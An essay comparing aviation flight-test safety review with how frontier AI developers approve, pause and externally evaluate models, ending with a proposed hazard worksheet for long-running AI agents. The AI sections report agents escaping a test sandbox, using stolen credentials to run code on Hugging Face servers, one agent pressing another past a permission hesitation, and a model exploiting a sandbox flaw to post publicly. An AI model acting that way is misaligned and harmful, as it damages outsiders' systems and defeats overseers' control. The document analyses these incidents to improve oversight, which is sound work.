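Fear of blame is a separate problem. A Bell 525 helicopter crashed in Texas in July 2016 without a working cockpit voice recorder, and the NTSB asked the Flight Test Safety Committee for advice on recording test flights. The committee's *Flight Test Data Recording Guidance* (2018) recommends assuring crews that employers won't use recordings to discipline them unless there is other evidence. It also recommends that companies treat all recorded data as "proprietary and sensitive" and limit it to people who need it. This restriction protects both pilots who made mistakes and manufacturers that don't want competitors to see their data. Federal law also gives some protection against lawsuits by barring the NTSB's accident reports as evidence in civil claims for damages.

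Military secrecy also keeps some lessons from being shared. *Fighter accidents rose in 2019 despite overall decline in mishap rates* (Air Force Times, 2020) reports that the Air Force's safety chief declined to detail what the service had done to reduce accidents because some safety information is confidential and privileged. Privilege encourages witnesses to be frank with investigators, but it also means a civilian manufacturer may never hear what they said.

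Lessons can also fail to spread within a single company. In November 1996 McDonnell Douglas twice damaged an MD600N helicopter, possibly the same one both times, while testing the heights and speeds from which a pilot can land without engine power. In another such test in January 1997, the rotor cut off the tail and the helicopter ended up on its side. According to the committee's list, the company had apparently not finished studying how to prevent a repeat, and had not given the pilot and engineer the information about the earlier accident. Those studies suggested that a difference of about one second in moving the controls was critical.

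### The committee's answer to the NTSB

In October 2012, after the Gulfstream crash, the NTSB recommended that the committee provide guidance on how manufacturers should run test flights and on their safety programmes, and that it encourage members to warn airports about high-risk tests. AOPA's *NTSB issues flight test safety recommendations* reports that the board wanted a response within 90 days. The committee's letter, which it described as an initial response, is dated 25 November 2014, more than two years after the recommendations.

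In that letter, *NTSB Recommendations A-12-59/A-12-60/A-12-61* (2014), the Flight Test Safety Committee accepted all three requests but had finished none of them. It had asked manufacturers for their best practices in a separate letter, which the FAA declined to co-sign. It was adapting a business aviation audit method for flight test departments, and it promised sample guides for airport firefighters. It expected to complete everything by September 2015.

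The main result came in February 2017. The Flight Test Safety Committee's *Flight Test Operational Guidance* (2017) is nine pages long and answers Gulfstream's mistakes quite closely:

| At Gulfstream | In the guidance |
|---|---|
| No safety officer in flight test | An independent safety officer who reports to senior management and can stop testing |
| Testing resumed after two unexplained rolls | A defined process that makes the safety review board meet again after a critical event |
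| The test leader planned, ran and analysed the tests | Managers answer for how much work their staff have |
| Analysis of the November tests came too late | Planned reviews of earlier results before any test that depends on them |
| Nobody in the trailer had the job of calling a stop | Named people monitor critical readings, and team members must call an abort if they doubt the safety margin |

The power to stop testing seems to go further than Gulfstream's own reform. The committee also produced the audit method and a checklist for coordinating with airports.

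This is good advice from people who knew the work, including a director from Gulfstream, but a volunteer committee can't make anyone follow it. The guidance calls searching earlier hazard worksheets "non-negotiable" and refers readers to the shared database, which received no new worksheets for years and then disappeared for about 18 months. In May 2026 the committee's work on the audit method was on hold pending a revised FAA order.

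### Have test accidents become rarer?

Flight-test accident rates have almost certainly fallen since the 1950s, but it is hard to say by how much, and harder to say why. Calculating a rate requires counts of accidents and flying hours, and test flying seems to have no good public record of either. Standard airline statistics don't help, because publications such as Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) leave out test flights.

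The committee's accident list can't fill the gap because it gives no flying hours and its sources range from official reports to newspapers and personal knowledge. It has a dozen entries for 1996 and apparently none for 2007 or 2008, a difference that probably reflects how much time the compiler had. It also seems to omit the 2009 F-22 crash.

Much better figures exist for military flying as a whole. GAO's *Military Aircraft Safety* (1996) reports that the most serious mishaps fell from 309 in 1975 to 76 in 1995, and from about 4.3 to 1.5 per 100,000 flying hours. Most of that flying was training and operations, which don't go before a test safety board. Since the rate there fell by almost two-thirds, a similar fall in testing would be weak evidence that the boards had helped. The Air Force has trouble explaining such changes too. It lost only three crewed aircraft in 2019, its second-lowest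 total, and its safety chief couldn't tie the decline to anything specific.

By October 2001, the F-15 test force at Edwards had flown more than 40,000 hours over 29 years without a serious mishap, according to the Air Force Test Center. At the 1995 rate for all military flying, a unit would average 0.6 serious mishaps in 40,000 hours and have about a 55% chance of having none (e^−0.6). The record therefore suggests that this unit's test flying was not much more dangerous than ordinary military flying, which is a real achievement. But a unit with a rate five times as high, 7.5 per 100,000 hours, would still have a 5% chance of a clean record, and articles tend to be written about units with clean records.

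Even a careful comparison would be unreliable because there are so few accidents. Suppose a test center has an accident every two years on average, and a new review process halves the risk. Over the next decade, it would have 2.5 accidents on average instead of five. But a center that had changed nothing would still have two or fewer about one time in eight, by chance.

Other safety improvements arrived over the same decades. Ejection seats save pilots but not aircraft, so deaths can fall while aircraft losses stay the same, and any assessment of review should count both. Simulators let teams find some dangers on the ground, and telemetry lets engineers see trouble developing in flight. Separating their effects from those of review is difficult even in principle, because a board often reduces a risk by asking for more simulator time or closer monitoring. Comparing reviewed flights with unreviewed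 ones wouldn't work because the most dangerous flights get the most review, which could make review appear to cause accidents.

No published study seems to isolate the effect of review boards on test accidents. The closest is *Using STPA to Inform Developmental Product Testing* (Montes, 2016), a doctoral thesis by an Air Force officer. Montes applied STPA, Nancy Leveson's hazard analysis method, to an Air Force test and compared the results with those of the usual safety planning, then surveyed professional testers about how useful the method was. Such a survey can show whether testers think a method finds more hazards, but not whether it reduces crashes.

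The cases in earlier sections don't show whether review reduces accidents. Reviewers looked at the X-31's new probe, the Osprey, the G650 takeoffs and SpaceShipTwo, and missed something important each time. But these cases are famous because review failed. The hazards that boards catch leave little public record, as do successful stop calls.

The case for review therefore rests mainly on reasoning about how it works. An outsider who asks what happens if the co-pilot pulls a lever early can prevent an accident, and a board costs very little compared with an aircraft. These reasons are enough to justify having boards, but we can't tell from them how many lives boards save or which kind works best. Researchers could learn more by studying unexpected test events, which are more common than crashes. Edwards already logs these events, so someone with access could check how often the hazard had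 already been listed on a worksheet, and whether a reviewer or the test team had put it there.

### Stall tests by ordinary crews

Some dangerous test flights take place outside test organisations. The NTSB's *Establish Pilot Training and Experience Qualification Criteria and Stall Test Plan* (2026) concerns two crashes of Hawker business jets. One killed two people in Utah in February 2024, and the other killed three in Michigan in October 2025. Both crews were deliberately approaching a stall, because the manufacturer requires such a flight after certain work on the wing. Parts of the leading edge must be positioned to within a few hundredths of an inch, and a small error can make the aircraft stall without warning and roll.

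The pilots normally flew these jets for their operators. In simulator training, they had learned to recognise and avoid stalls, but not to recover from a bad one. In Utah, ice had probably built up on the wings as the aircraft climbed through cloud. The aircraft stalled just as the stick shaker operated, and the crew pulled the nose up, which made the stall and the spin worse. In Michigan, the maintenance company had given the crew a list of experienced stall test pilots for hire, but the crew flew the test themselves. The NTSB was still investigating that crash when it published the report.

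The manufacturer had learned about this danger 20 years earlier. In May 2006 a crew from Raytheon, which then held the design certificate, stalled a related aircraft over Nebraska with frost on its wing. The aircraft was upside down within four seconds and fell about 11,000 feet before the pilot regained control. Raytheon then wrote a training syllabus that covered recovery, but put it only in an internal procedure for its test pilots. The aircraft later went out of production, so no production test pilots were left to use the syllabus. The certificate passed through two more companies before reaching Textron Aviation in 2016. Operators' manuals still required only that the pilot be "familiar" with the aircraft's stall behaviour and have some experience of stalling it.

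The societies would have struggled to close this gap. The manufacturer, Textron Aviation, has a link to the flight test community through its employee Rogerson, who chairs the safety committee. But the people who needed the lesson were airline-style crews, who had little reason to attend a flight test workshop and may not have thought of the flight as a test. In *Maintenance Check Flight Accidents*, Nagy found a similar problem with airliners and traced common patterns in such accidents to the underlying regulations.

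The Hawker crashes do not prove that test organisations are safer. Raytheon's crew were company pilots, and they went ahead after a mechanic on board told them about the frost. They had enough height and skill to recover, and perhaps some luck.

The NTSB issued seven urgent recommendations, five of them to Textron. It wants Textron to define who may fly these tests and to write a proper test plan with recovery procedures. Another manufacturer, Bombardier, already has a stall test manual for certain Learjets, with required ground and flight training, checklists, and a rule that only pilots it has authorised may fly the test.

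## Who approves and who can stop a frontier AI system

The crews in the Hawker crashes may not have thought of their flights as tests, and AI companies can make the same mistake with models they haven't released. A frontier AI developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, decides whether to train a model, whether to use it internally, and whether to release it. Each decision resembles clearing an aircraft to fly. Outside evaluators have mostly seen the model just before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because some of the worst risks arise while a company is still developing a model or using it internally.

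An incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 supports that argument. A swarm of its AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a testing area. They used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, to get information they needed for a task. A review held shortly before release would not have prevented this.

### OpenAI

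OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds. OpenAI doesn't deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risks. A model that reaches "Critical" must also have safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release it.

At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from different departments recommends which safeguards a model needs. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. The advisory group's role is similar to that of a safety board at Edwards, but all its members work for the company whose model they judge.

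The committee has more power. According to OpenAI (2025), it can delay a major release until safety concerns are resolved. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the committee could halt a release even if the model was within the company's risk thresholds. The committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who became its chair in 2024, did not sit on the company's own board at the time of the restructuring.

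This is the clearest case at the three companies of people outside management being able to block a model. There seems to be no public example of the committee using this power, though it could have done so privately. The power concerns releases, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face were still being tested.

It is less clear who now writes OpenAI's risk assessments. Its Preparedness team monitored catastrophic risks until August 2026, when OpenAI dissolved the team and gave its duties to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). The change might bring safety work closer to the engineers who build the models, but it also leaves no single team with the assessment as its main job. OpenAI said the same month that it was rewriting the framework, so the other roles may change too.

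### Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, bases its process on Risk Reports. Each report assesses the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models and gives the company's reasons for continuing to develop and deploy them. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, covers how the company writes, publishes and redacts these reports and when outsiders review them.

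*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, points out that Anthropic can use a report to signal that it considers the risk from the whole industry unacceptably high, even if it decides to proceed. A high rating therefore doesn't automatically stop a model, just as no risk level automatically rules out an Air Force test.

Anthropic may justify proceeding partly with a marginal risk assessment, which estimates how much danger the company adds to what its competitors already create. If it does, the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. The trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock and elect a majority of the board, according to Fortune's October 2026 article on the company's filing to go public.

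In April 2026, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the choice of reviewers, and promised it regular briefings. The trustees could presumably stop a model by refusing to approve a report that relies on marginal risk or, much more slowly, by electing different directors. If a report doesn't rely on marginal risk, they can request an outside review but don't seem to have a veto.

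At Anthropic, a responsible scaling officer oversees the policy. Under the October 2024 edition, this officer and the chief executive made the final judgment on whether safeguards were adequate. Anthropic gave the post that month to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, and doesn't seem to have announced a successor. Kaplan is well placed to understand the models, but he also helps lead the research that produces them, so he could not sit on the safety board under the Air Force's definition of independence.

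### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind asks its teams for a safety case, a structured argument that they have reduced a model's severe risks to an acceptable level. An "appropriate corporate governance body" reviews the case, and the model becomes generally available only if that body approves the case (Google DeepMind, 2025). In September 2025 the company extended these reviews to large internal rollouts of models that reach certain capability levels (SiliconANGLE, 2025). This extension is important because it requires a decision before the company's own staff start relying on a model.

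Google (2026) names the Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind as the body that approves model releases. It is harder to find out who sits on the forum or what happens when members disagree. The current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated 17 April, has a new governance section. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside critique, calls that section thin and says the framework still relies on internal judgment with limited accountability to outsiders.

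| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What reviewers judge | Whether safeguards match the model's capabilities | A Risk Report | A safety case |
| Who advises or reviews | Safety Advisory Group | Outside reviewers in some cases | A corporate governance body |
| Who normally decides | Company leadership | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer, under the 2024 edition | The same governance body, with a Launch Review forum for releases |
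| Who can block from outside management | Safety and Security Committee, for releases | Board and Trust, if the report relies on marginal risk | Nobody named publicly |

### Pauses, and a review that was skipped

OpenAI has disclosed two halts that came before any release. The first came after it had begun limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) reports that the model's persistence gave it more chances to take unwanted actions. Staff saw new kinds of failure that the company's tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests.

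OpenAI announced the second halt on 18 August, saying it had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards for its results. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the pause came after an unreleased model accessed external systems during an internal cybersecurity test. During the pause, OpenAI tightened the model's test environment, network access and permissions.

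These pauses show that a developer can stop its own work even when stopping is expensive. In both cases, though, a model had already done something the company's reviews had not prevented. Both pauses also seem to have been management decisions, so they are weak evidence about what would happen if reviewers wanted to stop and managers didn't.

Former OpenAI employees have said that an early deployment of GPT-4 in India violated the company's internal safety procedures. Microsoft was testing the model in its Bing search engine in 2022 and reportedly did not wait for approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. Such a board needs control over access to the model, because a partner that already has the model can deploy it without approval.

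OpenAI has since started to publish more about unexpected model behaviour. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, from September 2026, sets out how the company will track, investigate and disclose behaviour that goes against its intentions. It came with six reports covering the previous six months. The voluntary scheme resembles the Air Force's log of unexpected test events, but the Air Force also requires teams to put the affected test points on hold.

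### METR at Anthropic

Outside evaluators had little freedom until recently. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's account of the results before publication (METR, 2026).

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every frontier developer give a team of embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to doing so. He compared the evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

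Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR staff had begun receiving this access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six of them got company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require redactions. Two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, have less access and narrower rights to publish.

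METR's first report under these terms shows how much redaction can remove. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people from 12 August to 29 October and included about fifteen staff interviews. METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

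METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding information that could help other developers move faster. This is a reasonable concern, and METR had the right to tell readers about the redactions and whether its findings depended on them, but other experts still can't check METR's reasoning.

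A separate review shows what evaluators can add when they see the private material. In its public Risk Report for August, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher than two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

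In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers learned of this disagreement on 5 November, just over 16 weeks later. By contrast, a safety board at Edwards settles the risk level before the flight, and that level determines who must sign.

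Critics also question METR's independence. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, close ties to the company, and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that hosts some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors, if applied to METR, would probably require it to step aside.

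Gyges is right that METR lacks the authority of a bank supervisor, who acts for a government that can impose penalties. METR works at Anthropic by invitation. The argument about independence is less convincing since November, when METR published a disagreement with Anthropic on a question that mattered to the company. Social ties could still affect which questions the evaluators think to ask, and outsiders would find that hard to detect.

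### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. By 1 October 2026, OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The dispute that followed was about contact with an evaluator.

OpenAI says the three researchers broke its rules on confidential information. A spokesperson told CBS News (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*) that an investigation had confirmed this, and that the researchers had acted outside established procedures and broken "the trust essential to our work". On 9 October the company called it a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not publicly say what the information was.

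The researchers give a different account. According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he got no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving people's ability to monitor AI systems, and the researchers wrote in their letter that he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

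Both accounts could be partly true. An employee might share something with an evaluator for good reasons and still break a rule about how to share it. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in controlling its secrets, even when an evaluator is involved. But the company investigated the matter itself and hasn't published its evidence, so outsiders can't judge whether the dismissal was proportionate.

In their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety, and they urged the company to keep its promise to admit outside monitors. That fear is plausible whichever account is correct, because colleagues who don't know exactly what the three did wrong can't tell which conversations are safe to have. At Edwards, a reviewer who objects can at least add a comment to the test package, and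 the approving official has to read it.

### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI had set out its principles for such work about two months before it named its assessors. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that the principles included time for OpenAI to fix problems before an assessor published them. The delay makes sense for a security hole that someone could exploit, but it also lets OpenAI announce the fix along with the problem.

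OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November. The four assessors have different tasks:

| Assessor | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their own training or the controls on them, and whether anyone would notice | Six staff for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and how well its monitors work | METR sets its own priorities within that run; the work on monitors is a preliminary agreement |
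| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December, with one public report |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI, unlike METR's June agreement, doesn't let OpenAI block a report because it dislikes the result. Apollo explains that OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo treats its right to describe the limits on its work as an essential part of the deal. Apollo can't publish something it learned only from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses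 to confirm a point, Apollo can say so.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is the most detailed public account of an agreement between an AI developer and an outside assessor. OpenAI must approve each Transluce staff member who takes part, and it decides whether to grant their requests for further access. It doesn't pay Transluce, but it covers the computing costs. Transluce can publish which requests OpenAI refused. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will examine at least one of them.

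This last restriction matters because an unreleased model caused trouble in OpenAI's own cybersecurity tests. It means the public won't learn what Transluce finds about the kind of model that most needs outside scrutiny. However, the board's Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete report, and Transluce can take a dispute directly to the committee, much as the chair of an Air Force safety board can go directly to the commander. This access connects people who have seen the evidence with people who can halt a release, and it may be the most useful provision in the agreement.

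Contact with employees is more restricted. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to staff. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who approaches it and whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance. None of the assessors can read Slack, the messaging system where employees discuss their work. An engineer with a half-formed worry, like the one in the F-16 training film, is unlikely to ask the company for permission to mention it.

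OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. It plans a fuller assessment in early 2027. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors and thinks the pilot may well satisfy the White House Accord, but concludes that the pilot falls short of Altman's promise.

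Mowshowitz compares Goodfire's role to contract work, since its main readers are the researchers it is helping. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but Goodfire might receive another such offer, which gives it a financial reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. The pilot's protocols do include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods, which presumably limit how soon an assessor can take a job at the company it has assessed.

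Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's published terms give evaluators the power to stop a training run, restrict internal use or delay a release. Evaluators can inform the people who have those powers and make it embarrassing to ignore a finding.

### What the law requires

The laws mostly require developers to write down their own safety processes and report when something goes wrong. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. Developers must also send the state's emergency services office summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of models. These summaries give officials at least some information about a model before its release.

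New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the law applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation. That is a small sum for such a company, so the law probably depends more on the publicity a violation would attract.

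Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028. An annual audit can establish whether a company follows its framework, but the company may release and retire several models between audits.

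None of these three laws seems to give an official the power to halt a model. A state can punish a developer for failing to publish a framework or report an incident, but the developer decides how much risk its framework allows. Aircraft manufacturers are in a similar position with developmental flights, which the FAA doesn't have to approve one by one.

The European Union's AI Act is stronger. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice gives the details. Companies that sign it must report incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm, and must normally use independent outside evaluators. In May, OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to show how its practices match the code and the California law. It includes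 sections on how the company decides whether to accept a risk and who is responsible for managing it.

The Act also lets the European Commission require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and the Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. The EU is therefore the only one of the four jurisdictions that clearly gives officials the power to stop a frontier model. But the power concerns models on the European market, so it probably wouldn't reach a training run in California or a model that a company used only for its own research. OpenAI was using its agents for internal research when they broke into Hugging Face.

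## What an AI review board and abort authority would need

An AI developer could use the Air Force's hazard worksheet with few changes, for example before letting a new, unreleased model work on research tasks unsupervised for up to 24 hours at a time. OpenAI did something similar in 2026 with the long-running model whose internal use it later paused. Staff told the model to post its results only on Slack, but the project's instructions said to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the project's instructions. According to OpenAI, the model took an hour to find a weakness in its sandbox, an isolated environment that should have blocked outside access, and then posted on GitHub. Earlier models had given up on that step.

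### A worksheet for long-running access

The entries below are invented, but all four causes appear in OpenAI's accounts of its own incidents. The last column marks the entries nobody can yet fill in with confidence.

| Field | Entry | How firm is it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The model gains access to a computer, account or network outside its approved workspace | Firm: it has happened |
| Cause 1 | The task is impossible with the tools supplied, and the model keeps trying | Firm |
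| Control 1 | The task's owner shall give the model a way to report failure and shall limit its computing time | Fairly firm |
| Cause 2 | A service the model needs has an unknown security hole | Firm |
| Control 2 | The security engineer shall block outside connections at two independent points | Fairly firm, until a model finds holes in both |
| Cause 3 | Another agent passes on stolen credentials or unauthorised instructions | Firm |
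| Control 3 | The security engineer shall give each agent its own credentials, which expire after an hour | Fairly firm |
| Cause 4 | Training has rewarded cheating, and tests haven't revealed it | Unknown: nobody can say how often this happens |
| Control 4 | The monitoring lead shall run a monitor on all the reasoning and actions of the model and of any agents it starts | Unknown: nobody can say how much a monitor misses |
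| Effect | Stolen data, damage to other people's systems, or a copy of the model running outside the developer's control | Unknown: nobody can put a limit on the damage |
| Corrective actions | The monitoring system shall suspend the model and its agents and cancel their credentials. The on-call engineer shall look for anything still running and warn affected outsiders | Unknown for anything the model has hidden |
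| Go/no-go criteria | The monitor has caught a set of planted violations that day, the on-call engineer has tested the stop command, and no earlier result remains unexplained | Firm |
| Severity | Catastrophic | Fairly firm |
| Probability | Level C or worse | Unknown: a guess |
| Risk level | HIGH | Depends on that guess |
| Approver | The chief executive, with the consent of the board's safety committee | Firm, if the developer adopts the rule |

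Much of the evidence for these causes comes from the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation the agents were taking. The agents set up an unauthorised message board, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there were among those 198. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because it lacked permission. Another then wrote "GO" and set a six-minute deadline, and the first agent went ahead.

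The probability entry has the least evidence behind it, so HIGH is the sensible default for the risk rating. Suppose the developer runs 10,000 of these sessions during the approval period. To rate the risk MEDIUM, it would have to keep the total chance of a catastrophic escape below 0.1%, or about one in 10 million per session. Showing that with 95% confidence through testing alone would take about 30 million sessions without such an escape (3 ÷ 0.0000001), all of which would have to resemble real work. Ten thousand sessions is also a modest number, since developers acknowledge having tens of thousands of agents at work internally at any given time, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026).

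### Eight requirements

A review process for this run would need at least the following:

1. Voting reviewers hold no equity in the developer and don't depend on it for their next job.
2. The board of directors appoints the chair, who can report to it directly.
3. A named executive accepts the remaining risk in writing before the run starts.
4. Reviewers put their objections in writing, and the executive answers them before signing.
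5. An unexplained result puts the affected runs on hold, and the team can't lift the hold by itself.
6. Reviewers see every test or safeguard that the team has dropped, with the reason.
7. Monitors watch the model in real time and can stop it without asking the team.
8. Developers share records of incidents, including those that harmed nobody.

### Finding reviewers and protecting the chair

Employees of AI companies often hold equity, which would count as a vested interest under the Air Force's definition, so the first requirement excludes many of the people who know the model best. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, suggest that outside evaluators disclose conflicts, refuse payments that depend on their findings, and wait before joining a developer they have assessed or one of its competitors. They think banning anyone with earlier ties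 to a developer would be impractical because so few people have the expertise.

That shortage was obvious after the July break-in. Three people carried out METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), spending six days at OpenAI. They had roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries to review. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable and cost about $400,000 to run, as Charnock and colleagues report.

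A developer can ease the problem by having its own engineers attend as consultants without a vote, as a project's engineers do at an Air Force technical review, and letting two or three outsiders set the risk level. Outsiders also catch things that insiders miss. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) found important gaps in Google DeepMind's argument that a model was unable to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden aims of its own. The reviewers attributed the gaps to the state of the field rather than to the company, so other developers' safety cases probably have similar ones.

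*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) points out that engineers in other industries maintain a safety case from the start of development until the system retires. An AI review board could do the same by reopening the safety case whenever someone removes a control that the case relies on. The X-31 team needed such a rule when it removed the probe's heater.

Internal audit may be the best existing model for the chair. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, proposed a team that is independent of senior management, reports to the board of directors and takes complaints from whistleblowers. He warned that managers could still capture it. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, examined a version led by a chief audit executive inside the company with help from outside specialists. This arrangement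 exposes fewer secrets than hiring an outside firm for everything, though it may be less independent.

However, auditors check whether a company's controls work, and don't normally decide whether a particular run should start. An auditor who also chaired the review board would be auditing their own decisions. The chair should therefore be someone other than the auditor, but should report to the directors as an auditor does. The directors should also control the chair's pay and dismissal, since reporting directly to them does little good if the chief executive can fire the chair.

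### A risk that outsiders didn't accept

A test pilot knows the risks and can refuse the flight, and test ranges keep most of the public out of the way. However, Hugging Face had not consented when OpenAI's agents ran code on 41 of its production servers. The agents also broke into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, to look for answers. An executive can accept a risk to the developer's own systems but can't consent for outsiders.

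Chemical plants also expose people to risks they haven't individually accepted, but a public authority usually limits what a plant may do, whereas most AI laws leave the acceptable level of risk to the developer. Until governments set limits, a developer should at least need consent from people outside its management, which is why the worksheet gives the board's safety committee a veto. In Air Force practice, by contrast, a commander can overrule the reviewers. The veto is still a poor substitute for public consent, because the committee belongs to the developer. Charnock and colleagues would also send serious concerns to a government body if the company failed to deal with them.

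A developer could also appoint a counterpart to the Air Force's range safety officer, whose only job would be to protect outsiders and who could stop a run that threatens them.

The named executive is still necessary, because members of a committee can share responsibility so widely that none of them feels responsible. Charnock and colleagues want each developer to make a senior employee accountable for responding to evaluators' findings. That is useful, but that employee acts after the evaluators report, while a flight test approver has to sign before takeoff.

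If a model harms an outsider, the outsider's lawyers may be able to obtain reviewers' written objections. As a precedent, a court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. A developer's lawyers may therefore prefer reviewers to raise their doubts aloud. But an executive could then claim later not to have known about those doubts, which written comments make difficult at Edwards.

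### Holds, dropped tests and models that recognise a test

OpenAI published a timeline of the break-in that makes it possible to try the hold rule on a real case:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team sees an agent using the message board and notices forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to an evaluation whose agents are using the message board. On-call staff advise that stopping the run isn't required |
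| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have gained administrator-level control of an internal server, and take it offline |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume after repairs |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
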